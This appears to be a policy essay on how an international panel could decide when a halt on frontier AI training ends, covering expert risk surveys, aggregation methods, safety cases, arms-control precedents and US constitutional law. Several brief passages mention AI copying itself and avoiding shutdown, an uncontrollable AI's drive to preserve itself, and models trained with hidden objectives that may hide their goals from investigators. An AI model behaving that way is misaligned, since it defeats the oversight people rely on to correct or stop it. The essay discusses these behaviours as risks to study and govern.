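Most researchers' views fall between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers a standing panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) estimated the risks from various threats to humanity.

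| Who answered | What would have to happen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament participants, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 | Mean 21.5% on current practices, 12% with practical safeguards |
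| The institute's AI experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The rows describe different events, which explains some of the spread. Saeri and colleagues counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single large cyberattack might cause that without killing anyone. The institute's experts had to consider hundreds of millions of deaths within five years. Their answers also varied with how fast AI advanced, so with a 2% limit, the same experts could support opposite decisions depending on how quickly they expected developers to move once the halt ended.

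The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 figures in the table, which come from 1,321 authors who answered one version of the question. Others answered two similar versions, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports medians of 5% or 10%. Members of the public are much less consistent. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament asked them about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

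Some researchers object to the whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions reflected the outlook of people who already feared AI, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) didn't ask for probabilities. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, so these answers don't give a resumption panel the probability it would need.

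People who come forward to discuss AI risk tend to be more worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event where the median audience member, before the speakers began, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. A panel that recruited volunteers could also be skewed toward worried people.

Field found that beliefs about AI risk clustered among 111 AI experts. Those who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others exaggerated the danger. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research, while the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but the results suggest that neither group could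 fairly dismiss the other as ignorant.

### What happened when opposed forecasters argued

The two groups might disagree only because they haven't properly heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this possibility, in which people on opposing sides worked together to identify why they disagreed. In the spring of 2023 the institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

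By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone had changed sides. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why their estimates changed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

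Most of the disagreement concerned the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

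These differences came from different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from natural history, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which holds that perfectly rational people who know each other's conclusions can't disagree if they began with the same assumptions. The theorem doesn't rule out this disagreement, because the two groups began with different ones.

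Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the institute found the worried participants through its funder and the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously. Opponents in other fields have changed their views more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said the answer was complicated. But views on AI seem to change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. Three-quarters of them changed their rating by no more than one level. A treaty shouldn't rely on discussion to bring a panel's members to agreement.

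### Three ways to combine expert judgments

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organizer then shows everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their own. Anonymity keeps a famous member from swaying the others. Saeri and colleagues held three rounds, which 214 of their 272 experts completed. The experts largely agreed on who was most vulnerable to AI and who should prevent the harm, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Delphi works best when people disagree because they have misunderstood a term or lack a fact that someone else knows, but no expert has a record of past AI catastrophes to share.

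Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a different approach in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In his "classical model", experts first take a test on questions whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

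The calibration score measures how well the expert's results match those percentages:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are ten questions. An expert whose true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 3, 2, 2 and 3 and score about 0.002.

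The information score rewards precision. For a single question it is

information = ln R + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ),

where R is the width of the whole range of plausible answers and wᵢ is the width of interval i. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04. Cooke averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, such as 0.05, get no weight at all, however precise they are.

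Volcanologists used Cooke's method during the eruptions on Montserrat in the 1990s, when they could draw test questions from what they knew of other volcanoes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that short-term forecasting, the obvious source of test questions about AI, gives little help. The institute scored the 2022 tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

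The results were different for AI alone, where both groups underestimated progress but the superforecasters did so more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Whoever wrote the test could therefore influence the verdict through the choice of topics. Questions about AI progress would give more weight to the experts, who also had the higher estimates of extinction risk, while questions on a mixture of topics would leave the two groups about equal.

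The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary instead of weights. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. If confidence is high enough, it normally adds a likelihood, such as "very unlikely" for 0–10%. A panel on AI catastrophe would have limited evidence and low agreement, so it would have to report low confidence, and governments couldn't tell from that whether to go ahead. The likelihood terms are also too broad, since "very unlikely" covers both 0.5% and 8%, which are on opposite sides of a 2% limit.

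### How the choice of average can decide the outcome

Suppose a panel has ten members. Five put the risk of catastrophe from resuming at 0.1%, and five put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by ten:

(5 × 0.1 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 10.05%.

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which here comes to

√(0.1 × 20) ≈ 1.4%.

If the limit is 2%, the same expert estimates keep the halt in place when the panel combines them with the arithmetic mean but end it when the panel uses the geometric mean.

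The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all roughly right but err by some factor in either direction. The arithmetic mean makes more sense if one group is right, the other is wrong, and nobody can tell which. The adversarial collaboration looked more like the second case, because its two groups disagreed about what the future would look like and still did after weeks of argument.

Both averages have weaknesses. The geometric mean is sensitive to tiny numbers that nobody can justify. A single skeptic could halve it to 0.7% by lowering an estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, or push it past the limit by raising that estimate to 4%. The skeptics barely affect the arithmetic mean, which would stay at about 10% even if all five called the risk one in a million. The median, or middle estimate, doesn't help either, because if an eleventh member joined with an estimate between 0.1% and 20%, that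 estimate would become the median.

A better approach is to ask how sure the panel must be that the worried members are wrong. If w is the probability that they are right, the overall risk stays within the limit when

w × 20 + (1 − w) × 0.1 ≤ 2,

or when w is at most about 9.5%. The panel could then let training resume only if it were at least 90% sure that half its members were mistaken. This calculation doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it makes clear how much evidence the panel would need.

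Governments could write a rule for combining the panel members' estimates into the treaty before anyone gave an estimate, so that nobody could choose an averaging method to get the result they wanted. But anyone who knew the candidates' views could then predict the verdict from the panel's membership.

### Ways to avoid a single probability

The panel could answer narrower questions, which would leave its members less room to disagree. Besides resistance to misuse, Finke considers requiring a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain using understandable features inside it, or a mathematical proof that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Finke doesn't consider any of these conditions sufficient alone, so someone must still decide whether the solutions together make AI safe enough. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration would probably want different lists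 of conditions. The worried group's main cruxes concerned research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the skeptics' concerned deadly technologies and AI systems that sought power.

The treaty could also put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. A developer that wanted to train a model with 10^25 operations would claim that this wouldn't cause a catastrophe, then break that claim into smaller ones. It might argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model wouldn't try. The panel would examine the evidence for each claim and look for ways the argument could fail. Members would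 have to agree on whether the developer had proved its case, but not on a numerical estimate of the risk.

People who disagree about the risk will often disagree about the proof too. The model wouldn't exist yet, so most of the evidence would come from smaller models, and panel members would have to judge how far it applied to the new one. Developers also have an interest in persuading the panel. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. A panel could reduce this problem by paying an independent team to look for flaws in each safety case.

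Publishing dissents would show governments the disagreement that an average hides. The panel could report that five members put the risk near 0.1% and five near 20%, and explain why. But a government could then choose the view it preferred, much as the WHO's Director-General was free to choose when his mpox committee split in 2022. And if the panel has binding authority, someone still has to decide when its members split evenly.

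A default rule lets a divided panel reach a verdict by settling in advance what happens in a deadlock. If resuming training takes seven votes out of ten, a five-five split leaves the halt in force. Four members opposed to resuming could then prolong the halt for as long as they served. If the halt ended whenever the panel failed to agree, members who wanted to resume would have no reason to compromise. The treaty could lower the required majority from seven to six after five years, but members who favored resuming could then wait for the lower threshold rather than compromise.

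Keeping the halt is the better default for the first large increase, because an unnecessary delay is easier to correct than a catastrophe. States that want AI's benefits will accept this more readily if they expect new evidence to resolve the deadlock.

### Would a halt produce the evidence?

A halt would make some of the evidence easier to gather and the rest harder. Researchers could keep studying existing models, and they would have more time to learn how to detect hidden goals and control AI systems before the next generation arrived. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration cared most about this kind of progress. Finke adds that a few years under a halt would show how the restrictions affected safety research, which would help governments write better conditions for lifting them.

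The skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior in the real world. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, about six weeks after the institute's 2026 panel gave its estimates of catastrophic risk, was at least partly such a demonstration. But the most informative demonstrations might come from more capable models, which a halt would prevent anyone from training. The worried group said it would be reassured if years of progress passed without AI systems learning to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but the absence of those abilities would be much less reassuring if a halt had stopped that progress.

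Finke expects beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent, and proposes surveying experts in the United States and China to find unexpected agreement. But the UN's scientific panel has warned that the evidence may become clear only after it is too late to act. Incidents involving models already in use would provide some evidence during a halt, though Finke notes that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, and lists malicious people as the cause of 211 of them. Such misuse reveals little about what a more capable model would do on its own.

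Researchers could also create test questions with known answers. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. A resumption panel could run many such exercises on models below the limit and ask its members to predict the results. Their scores would be a better basis for Cooke's weights than forecasts about mathematics contests or the price of hydrogen. The scores still wouldn't show who was right about much more powerful systems, which might hide their goals better than any of the test models.

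The treaty could allow a few supervised training runs above the limit, in secure facilities and in small steps, to learn about those systems directly. The skeptics could then see whether greater capability brought dangerous behavior. The worried members might object that the halt was meant to prevent exactly these runs, and ask for a safety case before the first one began.

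## Why states keep security decisions away from international technical bodies

A panel could act on an agreed verdict only if governments had given it the power to do so. States let international bodies decide many things but have usually kept the final decision where their own security was at stake. In arms control, technical staff collect and analyze the evidence, while governments judge what it means or choose how to respond.

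### What a state gives up

A sovereignty cost is the freedom of action a state loses when an outside body can decide a matter for it. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) quotes the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal on how much this cost can vary. A state might only dislike the result on one issue, or it might lose control of a whole subject. At worst, the outside body intrudes on sovereignty itself, for example by interfering in how the state governs its territory and citizens.

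States accept some of the drawbacks of delegation because it gives them expertise, spares them constant renegotiation and makes their promises more credible. But Bradley and Kelley argue that these drawbacks are particularly serious for security decisions, because those decisions concern the survival of the state.

How much a state gives up by delegating a decision also depends on what it would have done anyway. By accepting the authority of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Dominican Republic in theory gives up the same freedom to build nuclear weapons as Iran. But as Bradley and Kelley point out, it gives up almost nothing in practice, because it has neither the means nor the desire to build them. A compute threshold would likewise restrict a country without advanced chips very little, but it would restrict the United States and China a great deal. Even if a hundred governments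 supported a powerful expert body, those two might be no more likely to accept it.

*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, predicts that states will delegate less when they want different things or when the voting rules don't match the real distribution of power. A resumption panel would face both problems. The country leading in AI and the one trying to catch up will often disagree about when to restart training, and neither will want a panel in which a small state's expert has as much say as its own.

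States are also reluctant to delegate because they can't know what they will eventually have let others decide. In the 1960s the United States agreed that the International Court of Justice could settle disputes under a treaty on consuls, which mostly covered matters such as their legal immunity. From the late 1990s the court used one provision of that treaty to rule on American death-penalty cases involving foreigners. The United States withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over disputes under the treaty in 2005. A government that signed an AI treaty would know even less about what its expert panel might be deciding in ten years.

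However, Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that states delegate more to outside bodies when they face uncertainty and when an agreement has many different parties. Almost half of the agreements in her sample delegated something. States most often delegated the settling of disputes, and a state gives up much less to a court that hears occasional disputes than to a panel that controls its most important technology. Her findings may therefore not contradict those of Hawkins and colleagues. Her sample of concluded treaties also leaves out any that states refused to sign because they would have had to delegate too much.

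### Who decides in arms control

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates measurement from judgment most clearly. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, is building a network of 337 facilities to detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. According to CTBTO (2026), over 90% of them are running, and the network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Every signatory government receives information within hours of a suspected explosion and can get the raw data as well as the staff's analysis.

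Staff at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) can report where an event happened, how large it was and whether it looked like an earthquake, but the treaty leaves the final judgment on whether it was a nuclear test to states. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The CTBTO's head said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, although very small explosions can escape detection. China denied the accusation, and the United States stood by it.

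Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a government that wants inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test needs the agreement of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. No such inspection can happen yet because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission of 187 signatories provisionally runs the monitoring network (CTBTO, 2025), which governments have funded for decades without completing the system for acting on its measurements.

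IAEA inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses and report what they find. A board of 35 governments then decides whether the country has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council decides how to respond. In November 2003 the agency's staff described a long series of Iranian breaches. The board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A developer that broke an AI halt could finish many training runs during a similar three-year delay.

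In June 2018, member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, its own investigators there could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used. A joint team with the United Nations had named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Britain then proposed giving the task to the OPCW's own staff, and the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two-thirds.

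Russia, Syria and Iran voted against the change. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the decision rewrote the treaty without an amendment. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a working group to review the new power, but members voted it down.

The OPCW's new team has since blamed Syria's air force for several attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. The team can't punish anyone, so governments decided on the response, voting in April 2021 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organization. The OPCW case shows that a majority can extend a technical body's powers over a great power's objection. This might reassure those who want a strong AI panel, but it would also give the United States and China a reason to insist on a veto over any change to the panel's mandate.

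### The exceptions, and how narrow they are

The closest precedent for letting a technical body end a restriction is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Security Council agreed in advance that its earlier sanctions resolutions would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had completed a list of steps. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. On January 16, 2016, the agency reported that Iran had finished, and the resolutions ended that day without another vote.

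The International Atomic Energy Agency had a narrow role in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Its inspectors could count centrifuges, but nobody asked them to judge whether Iran could be trusted. Some restrictions on arms and missiles also continued for years. Governments kept a way to reverse the lifting of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. The United States had already left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its nuclear limits.

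After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, and kept for itself the decision on whether Iraq had complied and the embargo could end. Hawkins and colleagues note that UN inspectors had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members kept pressing them for specific results. The embargo lasted until after the 2003 invasion, although American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The Council had grounds for doubt because Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, but a state considering an AI halt would notice how long a restriction can last when ending it takes a new vote.

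The Chemical Weapons Convention contains another exception, which lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory. The OPCW's staff must carry it out unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected country can't refuse, though it can shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. Inspections are much harder to start under the test ban treaty, where 30 governments have to vote in favor. But the OPCW's staff can only inspect, and by 2025 no country had ever demanded one of these inspections.

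The Euratom treaty lets the European Commission penalize companies that break the rules on nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a West German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after it exported enriched uranium by mistake. This authority is binding, but it applies to companies in countries that are already close allies, and it doesn't cover material that France holds for its weapons. The Commission is also a political executive that employs inspectors, not a panel of scientists.

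### How the United States and China treat outside authority

Recent American behavior suggests that states can see even an advisory body as too powerful. In 2024 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the International Health Regulations, adding a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". An amendment binds every member that doesn't reject it in time. The United States rejected these amendments in July 2025, one day before the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services said the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, although the WHO's recommendations remained non-binding.

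President Trump had already given notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American contributions. The departure took effect in January 2026. Sovereignty was therefore only one of several reasons for US policy. The policy also depended on who was president, since the Biden administration had helped negotiate the same amendments. A halt treaty would probably have to survive several changes of government.

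The Trump administration has taken the same position on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States later voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which can only write reports. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 involve only the two governments.

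China supports international institutions for AI. It voted for the UN panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But its proposals emphasize access to AI for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty, and they would not let an outside body stop a Chinese training run. China also opposed giving the OPCW the power to assign blame for chemical attacks. Its support for a larger UN role in AI is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a binding decision against its own developers.

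### Would a greater danger change their minds?

Finke expects sovereignty to matter less to governments that see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war. In the 1960s, governments widely believed that nuclear war could destroy them, and President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they might otherwise have considered an intrusion on their sovereignty. Finke calls this degree of control by an international body unprecedented.

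The inspections support the argument, and so do later events. After inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear program in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's board approved a stronger, voluntary inspection agreement, which more than 140 states have adopted.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspections only of countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five countries it recognizes as nuclear-armed, including the United States and China, kept their arsenals and accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A halt on frontier training would require the United States and China to accept the kind of outside control that the treaty exempts them from.

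When Washington and Moscow limited their own weapons, they used each other's inspectors. The New START treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A joint commission discussed disputes, and neither side could outvote the other. The two rivals opened their missile bases to each other because they feared nuclear war, but they still did not let a third party judge their compliance. The draft AI treaty that gives American and Chinese inspectors separate powers to block a training run follows the same pattern.

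In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onward, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused because it expected America's friends to dominate the authority, and because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country that is behind in AI could object on the same grounds to a panel that decides whether frontier training can resume.

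A greater danger also raises the stakes of being overruled. In the earlier example, a state that valued a lasting halt at 10 stayed out because it saw a 20% chance of being overruled at a cost of 60. If the state comes to see AI as twice as dangerous, it may value the halt at 20, and joining is then worth

20 − 0.2 × 60 = 8.

But suppose that what it fears most is a panel that ends the halt too early. The cost of that mistake doubles too, and joining is worth

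20 − 0.2 × 120 = −4.

Fear can therefore make a government want a halt more and trust anyone else to end it less.

### What would lower the cost

A narrow mandate would help most. If the panel could block a restart but never order one over the state's objection, the state would not have to fear an early restart. The loss from being overruled might fall back to 60 in the example, which would make joining worthwhile again. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests another way to narrow the subject. It argues that the two countries need to agree only on avoiding catastrophes that neither wants, not on privacy, censorship or military AI. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and would slow or stop specified work when those signs appeared. A panel that checked a short list of signs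 would resemble the IAEA in 2016 more than a world regulator, although dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than centrifuges are to count.

A time limit on the panel's authority restricts how much a state can lose. If that authority lapsed after five years unless governments renewed it, a government would only have to predict the panel's behavior over those five years. The drawback is that the panel's members would know each great power could threaten not to renew.

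An override lets governments correct a decision they consider disastrous. The panel keeps most of its authority if both great powers must agree to an override, but very little if either can use one alone. An intermediate version, which could be modeled on the Iran deal's procedure for restoring sanctions, would let one state reimpose the old compute threshold but not raise it.

States will also give up more control to people they helped choose. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments created in 1981 after the hostage crisis, has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses. According to Bradley and Kelley, the two governments also set aside money in advance so that the tribunal could work as independently as possible. American and Chinese appointees to a resumption panel could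 choose neutral members in the same way. The tribunal has made binding awards worth billions of dollars between two hostile states, but it decides claims about money and contracts, and neither government had to fear that a wrong decision would threaten its survival.

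## Whether constitutions allow a binding international decision

A government that let an outside body decide when training may resume would still have to give that decision legal force at home. Ratifying a treaty commits a state to other states, but its constitution determines whether the treaty also binds its own courts and companies. The problem is harder when an international body makes a decision years after ratification, because the legislature that approved the treaty never saw that decision. A panel's ruling could therefore bind the United States in its dealings with China without binding American developers.

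### The methyl bromide case

The closest American precedent concerns the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said that each country should take its stocks into account and permit new production only after users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need for the chemical.

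The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full amounts. It didn't reduce new production to account for the national stockpile, which seemed to be at least as large as the whole year's allowance, and it let growers without an exemption use the stockpile too. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that EPA had to obey the parties' decisions, because the Clean Air Act let EPA grant exemptions only if they were consistent with the protocol, and the protocol allowed only what the parties decided to permit.

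In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other countries help change a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions. The court avoided them by reading the protocol as an "agreement to agree", which created a political commitment that countries could enforce by negotiation but not in American courts. By comparison, it said, if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed.

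The United States had joined the consensus behind the methyl bromide decisions, but a resumption panel could rule against the American government, so a court would have even more reason to worry about who controlled the law.

Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately that the court had not decided whether American judges must follow an international tribunal when the United States has promised in a treaty to accept its judgments. The court also did not rule on the protocol's "adjustments", which Congress had expressly included in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. A case note, also titled *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), describes the ruling's constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks that weren't necessary to the result and don't bind later courts.

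### What the president can't do alone

Two years later the Supreme Court considered a 2004 judgment by the International Court of Justice, which required the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

The Supreme Court ruled for Texas in Medellín v. Texas (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* explains that neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum counted as enforceable federal law. The relevant treaties were not self-executing, meaning that courts could not apply them without a further act of Congress. The Court added that nobody had identified any country that treated such judgments as binding in its own courts.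 Congress could have passed a law to carry out the judgment but didn't, and Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008.

A president who supported a resumption panel therefore couldn't count on making its rulings binding just by ordering companies to obey them. Congress would have to act, which raises the question of how much of its power it may give the panel.

### How much Congress can give away

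The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from delegating it. But Congress can give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

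The case it discusses, the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates what the fund needs, and the commission then sets the charge that carriers must pay. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, holding that Congress had given the commission enough guidance and that the private company only made recommendations. Those recommendations couldn't take effect without the commission's approval, and how readily it gave that approval didn't matter.

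By analogy, an American agency could probably accept every finding of a resumption panel if it reviewed each one first. Letting findings become law whenever the agency stayed silent would be riskier. The fund's charge becomes final if the commission makes no change for 14 days, but the justices accepted this because the commission had already reviewed the figures and set the charge. The analogy is imperfect because an international body is neither a private company nor part of the US government.

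Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion could help either side. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the president has constitutional powers of his own. This favors a law that lets the president carry out a halt. But he also saw a serious problem in giving power to independent agencies, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. That objection would apply even more strongly to an international panel, which would be less accountable to American voters.

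*Major Questions About International Agreements* examines a related potential obstacle, the rule that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A halt on frontier training would surely be such a matter, so it would be safer for Congress to set the compute threshold in a new statute than to let an agency rely on an old one.

Another objection rests on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president to appoint senior federal officers, usually with the Senate's consent. Some scholars have argued that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention exercise federal power without such an appointment. The usual reply is that an inspector who works for an international organization holds no American office. Congress also required a warrant from an American judge before inspectors could search private property without consent, but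 this addresses concerns about unreasonable searches better than concerns about appointments. For a resumption panel, the risk would be greatest if its members could give orders directly to American companies, and much smaller if a Senate-confirmed official issued every order.

### Bradley's filter and its critics

Curtis Bradley, the law professor who wrote *The Concept of International Delegation* with Judith Kelley, thinks most of these problems are manageable if international decisions have no direct force in American courts. Congress can then decide whether to implement each one. Bradley values this as a "filter of the U.S. democratic process", according to Daugirdas in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013). Julian Ku, another law professor, broadly agrees in the same symposium. He and John Yoo would go further and presume that most modern treaties need legislation before courts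 can apply them.

Ku has also explained why international bodies might deserve more suspicion than federal agencies. Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes his point that these bodies operate largely outside the other means of federal control. For example, Congress couldn't rewrite a resumption panel's mandate by ordinary law, the way it can rewrite the Federal Reserve's.

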